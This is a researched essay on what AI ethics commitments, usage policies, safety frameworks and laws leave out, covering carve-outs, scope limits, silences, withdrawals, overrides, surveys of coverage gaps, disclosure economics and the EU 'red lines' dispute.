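# What AI ethics commitments leave out, and what the omissions show about incentives

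## What AI principles are and how a commitment can leave something out

An AI ethics commitment is a published statement by a company or government of what it will or will not do with artificial intelligence. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies wrote 18. Other authors included universities, professional societies, international bodies and a federation of trade unions. There are now hundreds of such documents.

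Every AI ethics commitment leaves something out. A company that promises never to build surveillance tools may exempt the police, or may never mention how it monitors its own staff. An omission is anything a commitment does not cover, whatever the reason. How much an omission matters depends partly on the type of document, because some bind nobody in particular and others can lead to court cases.

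### The kinds of document

AI principles are the shortest kind of commitment. They list general values or rules, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, and organisations usually adopt them voluntarily. They bind at most the organisation that issues them. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or employees, and 13 named no audience.

No regulator enforces AI principles as such, but in the United States they can be enforced indirectly. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note, pointed out that the announcement contained no enforcement terms, but that a company that broke its public commitments could still face the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection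 agency, which can act against unfair and deceptive practices. Another firm's note, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, called the commitments enforceable, while granting that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" give the companies some leeway. The FTC's list of AI actions (2025) includes requiring companies to substantiate their claims about AI safety and bias.

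This route depends on the wording of the promise, so if a company never promised anything about, say, the people who label its data, the agency has no broken promise to pursue. But according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, the agency argues that an omission can itself deceive consumers if it misleads them about the objectives of an AI system.

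A usage policy, by contrast, binds the developer's customers and users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, and Anthropic may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a user it only suspects of a violation. Users who break OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) may also lose access, and they appeal to OpenAI. So the developer writes the rules, looks for breaches and hears the appeals. Both companies undertake to report child sexual abuse material, but very little else in either policy binds the developer.

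A frontier safety framework is a developer's own set of rules for testing and restricting its most capable models. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and states what happens if it has. Twelve developers published one after the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, and notes that no standardised external audit of them exists. Each company applies its own framework, and its executives usually have the final say, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Laws and regulatory codes have begun to add requirements. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send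 each update to the EU's AI Office, and large developers under California law must publish theirs and justify any material change within thirty days.

Governments also write principles, sometimes for their own agencies, for companies or for one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) reviewed initiatives across Europe, China, India, the United States and Australia and found that almost none were legally binding. Their exception was a US executive order of February 2019, which only gave directions to federal agencies.

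Unlike voluntary commitments, binding law applies to people and organizations whether or not they sign up. A legislature writes it, and regulators and courts enforce it against everyone who falls within its definitions. Those definitions leave things out too. San Francisco's May 2019 ban on facial recognition covered city agencies and the police, so shops could still use the technology.

Contracts, the last kind of commitment, receive much less public attention than principles but often have more force. They bind the two parties, and usually only those parties can enforce them. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for business customers bars third parties from suing under it and sends most disputes to private arbitration. Someone harmed by a customer's use of the model may have a claim under general law, but not under the contract.

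### One commitment, taken apart

It is easier to see how things go missing from a text that starts out with very little missing. Take an invented company, Larkfield, and an invented commitment of two sentences:

> Larkfield will not use, sell or supply any AI system to track people without their consent. If an independent reviewer finds a breach, Larkfield will end the activity within 30 days. Only Larkfield's board may change this commitment, and only after 60 days' public notice.

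| Part | In Larkfield's commitment |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Larkfield |
| Activity | Using, selling or supplying any AI system to track |
| Whom it protects | People, with no limit by country or status |
| Condition | The person has not consented |
| Exceptions | None |
| Who may amend it | The board, after 60 days' public notice |
| What follows a breach | The activity ends within 30 days of an independent reviewer's finding |

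Political scientists have a formal version of this exercise, the "institutional grammar" that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced in 1995. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) splits a rule into six components: the responsible actor, the action, the receiver of the action, the context, the strength of the prescription, and the consequence of violating it. Only the actor, the action and the context are necessary, and a reader may have to infer even those. The table adds rows for exceptions and amendment, which are not separate components in the grammar, because many omissions occur there.

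Two of the grammar's components determine how much force a promise has. One is the consequence for breaking it. As *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises the scheme, adding an "or else" turns a norm into a rule. Without Larkfield's second sentence, the company would still promise the same thing, but nothing would happen if it broke its word. The White House commitments of 2023 were promises of this kind, with no stated consequence for breaking them.

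The other is the strength of the verb. Larkfield says it "will not" track people. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most frontier safety frameworks use much softer language for their commitments to pause, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Wording like this still mentions the activity but removes most of the obligation.

### Five ways to leave something out

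Start from the original commitment each time, and change one thing.

A commitment that includes the words "except at the request of a national-security agency" has a carve-out, an exception written into the text. A careful reader will notice the exception but cannot tell from the text how often it applies. Anthropic may agree to different use restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions. Both companies include these provisions in their public policies, but the provisions do not list who has benefited from them.

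Larkfield could instead keep the first sentence unchanged and add a footnote defining "tracking" as following a person's location in real time. It could then sell a system that reconstructs where someone went last month from stored camera footage. This is a scope limit, a definition or threshold that keeps some actors, systems or activities outside the text. It is harder to spot than a carve-out because the promise still looks absolute and the reader has to think of the excluded case. Anthropic closes this gap by also naming the analysis of previously collected data. Thresholds can exclude a great deal. Where the 2023 White House commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that this excluded every model already released, including GPT-4.

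Larkfield's commitment would be an example of silence if it had never included the word "use". It would promise not to sell or supply tracking systems, but never mention whether Larkfield may track its own employees. A reader would have to know already that companies monitor their staff, and then notice that the subject is missing. Even the original version is silent on many things, such as who labelled the images that trained the system and what they were paid. A silence can be hard to distinguish from a scope limit. A workable test is that an omission is a silence if the reader can't point to any words that exclude the subject.

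A withdrawal happens over time. Suppose Larkfield's commitment stands for a year, and then the company posts a new version that replaces "will not" with "will avoid, where practicable". Somebody who reads only the new page can't tell that this mild promise replaced a strict one. Larkfield's amendment clause guards against this by requiring 60 days' public notice. Real clauses tend to be looser. OpenAI may change its policies by posting the update on its website. It gives a customer thirty days' notice if it decides, in its sole judgment, that the change materially affects that customer.

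Readers can reliably detect changes to a policy only by comparing it with old versions, which some companies keep. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company could act if it "learn[ed]" of a violation; it can now act on suspicion alone. That change tightened the rules for users, but a loosening would be just as hard to detect without both versions.

Zhu compared successive versions of frontier safety frameworks from seven companies and checked whether the developer's own changelog or announcement would have revealed each material change. Eight of the twelve pairs of versions came with a changelog or announcement (xAI published none for its four). Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, and the developers' accounts failed to identify 252 of them, or 64%. The figure is 30% on a more lenient count, which gives credit if the account names the general class of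 commitment that changed. On the strict count, 70% of loosened commitments went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

Google DeepMind, for example, dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold about AI speeding up research, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding, no second human coded the texts independently, and the coders often disagreed about whether an announcement had fully or only partly disclosed a change. The difference between loosening and strengthening is more reliable, since it appeared in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu does not infer a motive from it.

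An override is another document that takes precedence over the commitment. For example, Larkfield signs a customer contract that permits tracking and prevails over any Larkfield policy. Of the five forms, an override is the hardest to detect, because the published commitment stays the same and commercial contracts are mostly private.

Ordinary contract terms can create exceptions to a company's published policies. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement ranks the documents that make up a deal, with the order form first and the company's policies, including its usage policies, last. A signed order form could therefore allow what a published policy forbids. Under the same agreement, most policy updates don't apply to order forms that both sides signed earlier, so the policy on the website today may not be the one that governs a large customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also take precedence over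 the customer's agreement if the two conflict.

Buyers can also write terms that override an AI company's policies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US government, drafted such a clause in early 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) provides that "this clause controls" if it conflicts with the policies of the contractor or of the AI company behind the system, and that the system must not refuse to produce outputs because of either company's discretionary policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that a later draft pulled back the government's licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". Outsiders could follow this dispute only because GSA put its drafts online.

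### Why an omission is not in itself a fault

None of these devices proves bad faith. A text can be short on purpose, and a one-page list of values can't cover every use of AI. It can also be limited to one subject. Frontier safety frameworks deal with catastrophic risks from the most capable models, so it would be odd to fault one for lacking a section on warehouse wages, but it is fair to ask whether the company deals with wages anywhere else.

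The author of a commitment may also leave something out because existing law covers it. Daly and colleagues list the bodies of law that already apply to AI, including data protection, intellectual property, fundamental rights and administrative law. OpenAI states that its rules are no substitute for legal requirements. A commitment that omits privacy in a country with strong privacy law may lose very little.

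A global company may publish the same principles in countries with different laws. When Daly and colleagues wrote in 2019, the EU's data protection regulation had been in effect for about a year, India had no data protection law, and Australia had no comprehensive, enforceable protection of human rights. The company's silence on privacy could therefore be harmless in Berlin but a real gap in Mumbai. Daly and colleagues also found that ethics initiatives often failed to take account of existing law at all, so the claim that the law covers an omission needs checking each time.

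Any gap raises two questions. The first, about incentives, is whether organisations tend to leave out the areas where they earn or risk the most, or whether brevity, purpose and existing law explain the pattern just as well. The second, about prediction, is whether harm or public controversy later arose more often in the omitted areas than in the areas the text covered. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because a company might exempt its most profitable business without any harm following, and harm might come from something that everyone left out because nobody had thought of it.

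## What surveys of AI principles found missing

Testing whether organisations leave out the areas where they earn or risk the most requires first knowing what they leave out. Researchers have studied this since 2019, usually by collecting a set of documents, listing topics, and counting how many documents deal with each one. The results depend heavily on which documents and topics they include, and no two surveys made the same choices.

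### The first counts

Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of their 84 documents under eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, with 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness with 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm with 60 each, and privacy with 47. The least common were sustainability with 14, dignity with 13 and solidarity with 6. Any reference to the environment or to energy counted towards sustainability, so about five documents in six mentioned neither. The survey also found that the United States and the United Kingdom together issued 34 of the documents, while no African or South American country issued one of its own.

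The eleven headings are so broad that they hide gaps. "Justice and fairness" covers bias, accessibility, the right to challenge a decision and the distribution of benefits, so a company that promises unbiased software is counted the same as one that promises to share the gains from automation. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what each principle meant and whom it applied to.

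*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) looked for omissions in a smaller set of guidelines. The preprint compared 21 guidelines on 22 issues, and the 2020 journal version covered 22 guidelines. An issue counted as covered only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph, though brief mentions were enough in very short guidelines. Privacy, accountability and fairness each counted as covered in 17 of the 21 guidelines. Only two guidelines covered the protection of whistleblowers. Only one covered what Hagendorff called the hidden costs of AI, such as energy, raw materials and the low-paid work of labelling data and moderating content. It was the 2018 report of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, so none of the company guidelines covered these costs.

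Somewhat more guidelines, seven in all, mentioned military use and the AI arms race. Among the lists issued by OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and IBM, only Google's did. No guideline mentioned industry funding of university research. The Asilomar principles of 2017, which were in the sample, include a clause about planning for existential risks, although Hagendorff reported that no guideline discussed existential threats from AI. Hagendorff also noticed that the most common issues were ones for which engineers had already built technical fixes or could do so.

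In an early comparison between types of author, the survey also found that industry guidelines covered 9.1 issues on average, against 10.5 for those from science. The gap looks small because Hagendorff's industry group includes two editions of a guideline from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The second edition has more than 100,000 words and covers 18 issues. Without the two IEEE texts, the industry average drops to 6.8. Length explains part of the difference, since Microsoft's principles came to 75 words. Hagendorff also left out most corporate policies and kept a few that were well known from the media, so the sample is weak evidence about ordinary companies.

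Both surveys used lists of topics that mostly concern what an AI system does. In *The Ethics of AI Business Practices*, Attard-Frost (2022) summarised a review, written with two co-authors, of what 47 guidelines said about the companies themselves. The reviewers checked whether the guidelines applied four familiar principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency) to business decisions. Fairness, for instance, usually means that a hiring algorithm should treat applicants equally. Applied to business practices, it means that the AI company should recruit and manage its own staff fairly and compete fairly with other firms.

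The reviewers concluded that guidelines concentrate on automated decisions and neglect the business around them, including investment, marketing, sales and the management of technical staff. Attard-Frost's example is Google's firing of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two researchers on its ethical AI team, which guidelines about data and model behaviour don't cover.

The review did find eleven themes about business conduct in the 47 guidelines, including internal review boards, outside oversight, and when a company may withhold information as a trade secret. A thematic review like this is better at showing which subjects come up at all than how rare they are. The guidelines came from governments, industry and civil society, so the result describes AI ethics guidelines in general, not only those written by companies.

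### Do companies leave out more than governments?

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) is the best direct comparison. It covers 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies wrote 54 of them, companies wrote 26, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which here include universities and professional associations, wrote 32. Two researchers separately scored every document on 25 topics, giving 0 if the topic was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantive treatment, and then settled their differences.

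Public documents covered 16.6 of the 25 topics on average, NGO documents 15.5, and company documents 12, so company documents left out about half the list and public documents about a third. The average score across all topics was 1.02 for public and NGO documents and 0.76 for company documents.

Company documents were also much shorter, averaging 14 pages against 39 for the public sector and 46 for NGOs. Schiff and colleagues tried to allow for length when they scored depth, so a single clear sentence in a one-page code could earn a 2. But a short text still has less room for a 15th or 16th topic. When they averaged only the topics each document discussed, the three groups scored about the same, between 1.5 and 1.63, which suggests that companies covered fewer topics but in similar depth.

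Companies, NGOs and governments also emphasized different subjects. Company documents gave relatively high priority to bias, transparency, consent and trust. NGOs paid more attention than companies to accountability, hostile use and misinformation. Governments stressed economic growth and unemployment far more than the other two groups, but did not give similar attention to inequality or human rights.

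The documents also differed in how they dealt with enforcement and outside scrutiny. More than half of the public-sector documents discussed in detail how a specific law applied to AI, compared with one in three NGO documents and one in five company documents. A single organisation or a small committee wrote about three-quarters of the company documents in a closed process, while about three-quarters of the public-sector documents involved at least several organisations or a moderate number of people. Schiff and colleagues relied on what each document disclosed about its own drafting, so they may have missed some consultation.

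Perhaps the most telling omission is not in their scores. While designing the study, they considered recording whether each document proposed a way to monitor or evaluate compliance, and whether the monitors would be insiders or outsiders, but they dropped the idea because almost no document in any sector addressed it.

The sample stops in mid-2019 and includes only documents with an English version, which favours rich countries. An organisation may also cover a topic in a document that the study didn't collect.

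Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them, or 3.8%, contained any form of the word "ethic", and 11 of those contained it once. The 2024 articles alone contained "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "risk" 386 times. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI filed under "Ethics & Safety", 7 contained the word "ethics" in the text.

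This count is of words, so it would miss an article about privacy or racial bias that never uses the word "ethics". The figures show that OpenAI describes its responsibilities in terms of safety, but they are weak evidence that it ignores any particular issue.

### Why usage policies complicate the picture

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) seems to contradict the evidence so far, which suggests that companies say less than governments. It reviewed eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine developers, line by line, recording every risk that a text explicitly named. Sorting these by hand, without language models, produced 314 categories in 45 broader groups, such as harassment or automated decision-making.

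The companies' combined list of risks was broader than the governments'. Of the 45 groups of risks, EU rules touched on 23, Chinese rules on 23 and the US executive order of October 2023 on 20. The EU figure includes non-binding explanatory passages, and the EU's AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven groups. Anthropic, OpenAI, Stability AI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek each covered more than 70% of the groups.

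The company policies still had large gaps. All 13 sets of policies, drawn from 16 documents, covered privacy violations and harassment, but only six explicitly discussed the unsafe autonomous operation of systems, meaning the use of AI to run them without a human in the loop. Only one set covered non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI's 2024 usage policies covered deterring people from voting. None covered what the taxonomy calls disempowering workers, which includes undermining workers' rights, worsening job quality and excessive surveillance of staff. The US executive order named all three. The policies date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI's 2024 version dropped the military and warfare category that appeared in its 2023 version.

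Companies can say less in one study and more in the other because the studies cover different kinds of document. Schiff and colleagues read general statements about AI and ethics. AIR 2024 covers usage policies and deliberately excludes frontier safety frameworks. A usage policy can describe other people's misconduct in great detail. AIR 2024's harassment group alone contains 11 categories, including trolling and cursing. But workplace surveillance by the developer itself would be out of place in such a document. The finding that companies list more risks than governments is therefore compatible with their saying little about their own conduct.

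The comparison also makes companies' policies look more thorough than they are, for two reasons. First, the researchers left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese start-up 01.AI because they were too general to yield any new categories. That makes sense for building a taxonomy, but it removes the vaguest policies from the comparison. Second, the combined list counts a risk as covered if a single developer names it, though individual policies could cover much less. Mistral, the French developer, had no specific prohibitions on societal risks such as fraud or political manipulation, and relied on a general ban on illegal content.

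A longer list of categories isn't always better, because some of DeepSeek's and Baidu's extra categories, such as "subverting state power", come from Chinese censorship rules. These two companies are the clearest evidence that law affects what a commitment contains. Their policies covered more than 90% of the risks listed in China's rules for generative AI services. The exceptions were unsafe autonomous operation and advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine. In those areas, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found that the companies' disclaimers made users "bear all risks associated with using this Service".

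### The large mappings of 2026

Reading documents by hand limits a survey to a few hundred at most. Newer mappings use a language model to read the documents, and they cover a different kind of text. They draw on AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents, including bills that never passed, kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a project that catalogues AI risks, had mapped more than 1,000 of these documents by April 2026.

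According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the five risks that the most documents covered were security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five that the fewest covered were the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from interactions between AI agents, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

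Most of the documents behind the ranking are from the United States and many are only proposals, so they do not represent the world. The language model also tended to report coverage that wasn't there when a text used a lot of governance language, which most clearly affects the governance failure category. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* said that the model did not understand this category well enough for anyone to rely on its high rank. The low ranks are more reliable, since a model that over-reports coverage would make gaps look smaller than they are.

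Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) narrowed the archive to 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 and published the counts in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They distinguished documents that only mention a risk from those that set out specific measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it, of 684 | Documents with specific measures |
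|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 36 | 7 |
| Centralisation of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
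| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 0 | 0 |

Almost half of the documents mention security, and about one in eighteen mentions environmental harm. Environmental harm, exposure to toxic content, and AI that pursues its own goals each appear in 38 documents. Specific measures appear in 17 of the documents on toxic content and 10 of those on AI's goals, but in only two of those on the environment. For every risk on the list, including those mentioned most often, fewer than half of the documents that mention it propose anything specific.

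Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk. The experts gave finance and insurance the highest possible median rating for 17 of 24 risks. Yet for every broad type of risk, fewer than 30% of the documents that cover it mention the sector. Only 20% of the documents about fraud and scams mention it.

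This apparent gap may be mostly an effect of the archive. AGORA generally excludes laws that apply to AI without being about AI, and finance already has a great deal of general regulation. Hung and colleagues say that their figures measure attention in documents, not whether anyone is protected. Their method also gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. They did only limited checks of the language model, comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents before the full mapping.

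*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a much smaller survey, reached a similar result. It scored 21 governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement, and the average was 0.64. The instruments barely addressed economic and societal risks and had almost no enforcement mechanisms. The scores are one person's judgments in a forum post, so the exact average means little, but the pattern doesn't depend on a language model's reading.

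Lack of awareness is unlikely to explain these gaps. The MIT researchers had earlier collected published frameworks that classify AI risks, mostly from academic and industry literature. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reports that 73% of these frameworks included socioeconomic and environmental harms, nearly as many as the 76% that included system safety and failures. The contrast with the federal documents is weaker than these figures suggest, because the MIT category of socioeconomic and environmental harm also includes governance failure and competitive races, which federal documents mention often. Still, the people who write lists of AI risks plainly know about such harms.

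### What recurs and where the surveys disagree

Environmental impact is the most consistent gap. It appears in 14 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read, and in 38 of the 684 that Hung and colleagues mapped seven years later. Hagendorff, who looked specifically at the impact of building and running AI, found it in one of 21 guidelines. The surveys used different documents, topic lists and coders, so the gap is unlikely to be the result of any one method.

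Whether labour is missing depends on which part of the subject a survey asked about. Unemployment was one of governments' main themes in the comparison by Schiff and colleagues, but what employers do to workers with AI gets far less attention. None of the 13 sets of company policies covered it, and only 36 federal documents mention inequality or declining job quality. Just one guideline in Hagendorff's sample addresses the people who label data and moderate content.

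The third recurring gap, and the hardest to quantify, is the developer's own conduct. Attard-Frost's review found that guidelines neglect business practices, and Schiff and colleagues found almost no provision for monitoring. Most of the other surveys had no topic for developer conduct. A survey can only reveal gaps in the topics it covers, so one whose topics come from the documents themselves, as AIR 2024's did, cannot find a risk that every document left out.

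Counting topics also misses most exceptions, scope limits and overrides. A policy that forbids surveillance except by the police gets the same mark as one that forbids it entirely. Hung and colleagues found that 415 of the 684 federal documents mention national security, more than mention any other sector, and that 282 of those set out specific measures. Their method counts this as excellent coverage, but it doesn't show whether the measures restrain military AI or exempt it.

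The surveys disagree most about catastrophic risk and misinformation. Hagendorff thought existential threats were absent and found hardly any discussion of political abuse. Schiff and colleagues listed existential threats and misinformation among the least-covered topics, and noted that the documents that did discuss existential threats mostly dismissed them as uncertain or unrealistic. Of the federal documents, 123 mention AI with dangerous capabilities and 130 mention disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns. By 2024, OpenAI's website was full of language about risk.

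Some of this difference must come from comparing ethics guidelines with federal legislation. But a real change also seems likely, since Schiff and colleagues stopped collecting documents in 2019, before any developer had published a frontier safety framework. Environmental harm stayed near the bottom of the list over roughly the same period.

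## Why organisations leave things out

People who compile lists of AI risks know about energy use, job quality and the conduct of developers, yet most commitments barely mention these issues. Economists have a theory of when people withhold information, and its simplest form predicts that almost nobody will.

### Why silence should not pay

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In it, a seller knows how good its product is and the buyers don't. The seller can't lie, because buyers can check anything it discloses. It can say nothing, but buyers will notice and wonder why.

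Suppose five AI companies are scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on how well they treat the people who label their data, and each has a different score. Each can publish its true score or stay silent, and each wants customers to think as well of it as possible. If all five stay silent, customers will assume each has the average score, 3, so the companies with scores of 4 and 5 gain by publishing. Once they do, the average among the remaining three drops to 2, so the company with a score of 3 publishes too. The average of the last two is then 1.5, so the company with a score of 2 publishes. Customers then know that the silent company has a score of 1, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

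Now suppose that half the customers are more trusting and assume any silent company scores 3, the industry average. Companies 4 and 5 still publish. So does company 3, because silence would earn it an average of 2.5 (3 from the trusting half and 2 from the sceptics). But company 2 would get 2 by publishing and 2.25 by staying silent (the average of 3 and 1.5), so it stays silent. Company 1 does too, and customers can't tell the two apart. With these scores, company 2 stays silent whenever more than a third of customers are trusting.

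The same result can occur without gullible customers. Suppose everyone is sceptical again, but publishing costs a company the equivalent of 0.6 points in lawyers, audits and staff time. Company 3 still publishes, because that leaves it with 2.4 rather than 2. Company 2 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 1.4 instead of 1.5. The same two companies are silent in both cases, so an outsider who sees only which companies published can't tell the cases apart.

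*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of how sceptical people are when information is withheld. One player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many of the receiving players were not sceptical enough about what they weren't told, at least until they had repeated feedback. A column on voluntary disclosure at VoxEU, an economics website, argues that policymakers should therefore help customers interpret silence.

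Readers of AI principles rarely get that kind of feedback, because nobody tells them what the missing section would have contained. But they include regulators, journalists and corporate buyers, who have more practice than the players in a laboratory game. The experiment is good evidence that trusting readers exist, but not of how common they are in any real audience.

The theory also fits facts that a reader could check, such as whether a company lets outsiders inspect its models, better than promises to be fair in future, which a reader can't check. And in the example, every customer knows that each company has a score. A reader who has never heard of data labelling won't assume that a silent company scores 3 or 1, because the question won't come up. Companies therefore lose least by staying silent on subjects that the public hasn't thought about.

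### Publishing the good half

Most companies publish something, but a published promise tells readers about a company only if making it would burden a careless company more than a careful one. Economists call such a promise a signal. "We value fairness" is equally easy for any company to say. Larkfield, an invented company, promises to stop within 30 days if an independent reviewer finds a breach. This is a better signal because it is a burden mainly for a company that expects the reviewer to find one.

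A company can also publish only its good results. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models this for environmental reporting, with an activist group that may audit a company and penalise it for disclosing only the positive parts of its record. In the model, companies with better expected performance don't always disclose more. A 2006 version also identifies conditions under which punishing greenwash makes a company less forthcoming.

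An example with invented numbers shows how checking for greenwash can backfire. Suppose a company called Larkfield has a good record on bias and a bad one on energy use. The public would rate it 5 if it published both records, 8 if it published only the one on bias, and 6 if it published neither, since a silent company might not have measured anything. With nobody checking, Larkfield publishes only its record on bias. Then an activist group starts checking, catches half-truths half the time, and lowers the company's rating by 8 points whenever it does. The half-truth now earns an average rating of 4, so Larkfield publishes nothing and is rated 6. The greenwash has stopped, but the public has lost the information on bias as well. If the public had rated silence at 3, the same penalty would have led Larkfield to publish both records.

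In theory, a weak threat of audit leads companies to make selective commitments. A strong threat leads them to make full ones if readers distrust silence, and short, bland ones if they don't. Kim and Lyon extended the theory to firms that play down their environmental achievements, a practice they call "brownwash". Companies may therefore behave well in areas where they have promised nothing.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that selective publishing is common. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), an article on the sociology blog Work in Progress, describes companies that disclosed many relatively minor environmental indicators but not the more important ones. It identifies scrutiny from civil society and the spread of global transparency norms as key influences on whether companies do this. That fits the models, although a company can also stop publishing selectively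 by publishing nothing.

Corporate codes of conduct on labour are a closer precedent for AI principles, because they are also voluntary. The International Labour Organization (ILO) reviewed such codes in the late 1990s, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did so soon afterwards. Both found that the codes mentioned freedom of association, which includes the right to form and join a union, much less often than health and safety or discrimination. Self-interest is an obvious explanation, since a company runs its own safety programme but has to bargain with a union. A more innocent explanation is that some countries where suppliers operated restricted independent unions by law, so a company could not easily promise them there.

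Burnat and Davidson (2026) modelled the same problem for AI in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. A vendor decides how open its system will be to checking and how much to spend on preventing harm. The buyer insists on a minimum of openness, such as documentation or standard test results. It decides how closely to monitor the system only after it has built its work around the product and would find it costly to switch.

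Extra openness gives a regulator more evidence to use against the vendor, so the vendor discloses only the minimum. A buyer that can't credibly threaten to leave gains little from finding a fault, so it monitors less. Less monitoring produces less evidence and fewer penalties, so the vendor spends less on safety. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets every visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

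In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and eliminating it would be best for society. The chance falls to 37% when the buyer can recover only a tenth of its losses after finding evidence, and to 27% when it can recover half. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. The argument doesn't depend on locked-in customers, because the same equations with no switching costs still give a 21% chance of harm. In the model, proxy compliance occurs when independent audits are absent, other enforcement is weak and switching costs are high enough.

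These numbers are illustrative. The model has one vendor and a single round, so it leaves out competition and long-run reputation. It also doesn't address the wording of policies, and Burnat and Davidson present its implications for documentation and contracts as hypotheses. The natural hypothesis for commitments is that companies will write at length about whatever buyers ask to see and very little about letting outsiders check. That would fit the lack of monitoring provisions that Schiff and colleagues noticed, but governments and NGOs, which the model doesn't cover, left out those provisions too.

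### How "red lines" left the EU's guidelines

In the models, an organisation is a single decision-maker. In practice, committees write many commitments, their members want different things, and outsiders seldom find out who removed what. The European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 8 April 2019, are an exception, because members of the drafting group argued in public about what was removed.

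The group had 52 members. In his slides, one of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, counted 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society (Metzinger 2019). In *No red lines*, an article that draws on interviews with several members, Klöver and Fanta also count the lobbying associations as industry, which brings its total to 26, half the group. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, used to work for Nokia and sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

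Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed published just after the guidelines, Metzinger wrote that the chair gently asked whether they could take out the phrase "non-negotiable", and that many industry representatives, along with members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing "red lines" from the whole text. Three of the red lines disappeared, the others were weakened, and the published guidelines use the phrase "critical concerns".

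Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account, saying that industry members played down the risks and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment on this. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued on the day of publication, Bonefeld-Dahl called the result a breakthrough by a very diverse group.

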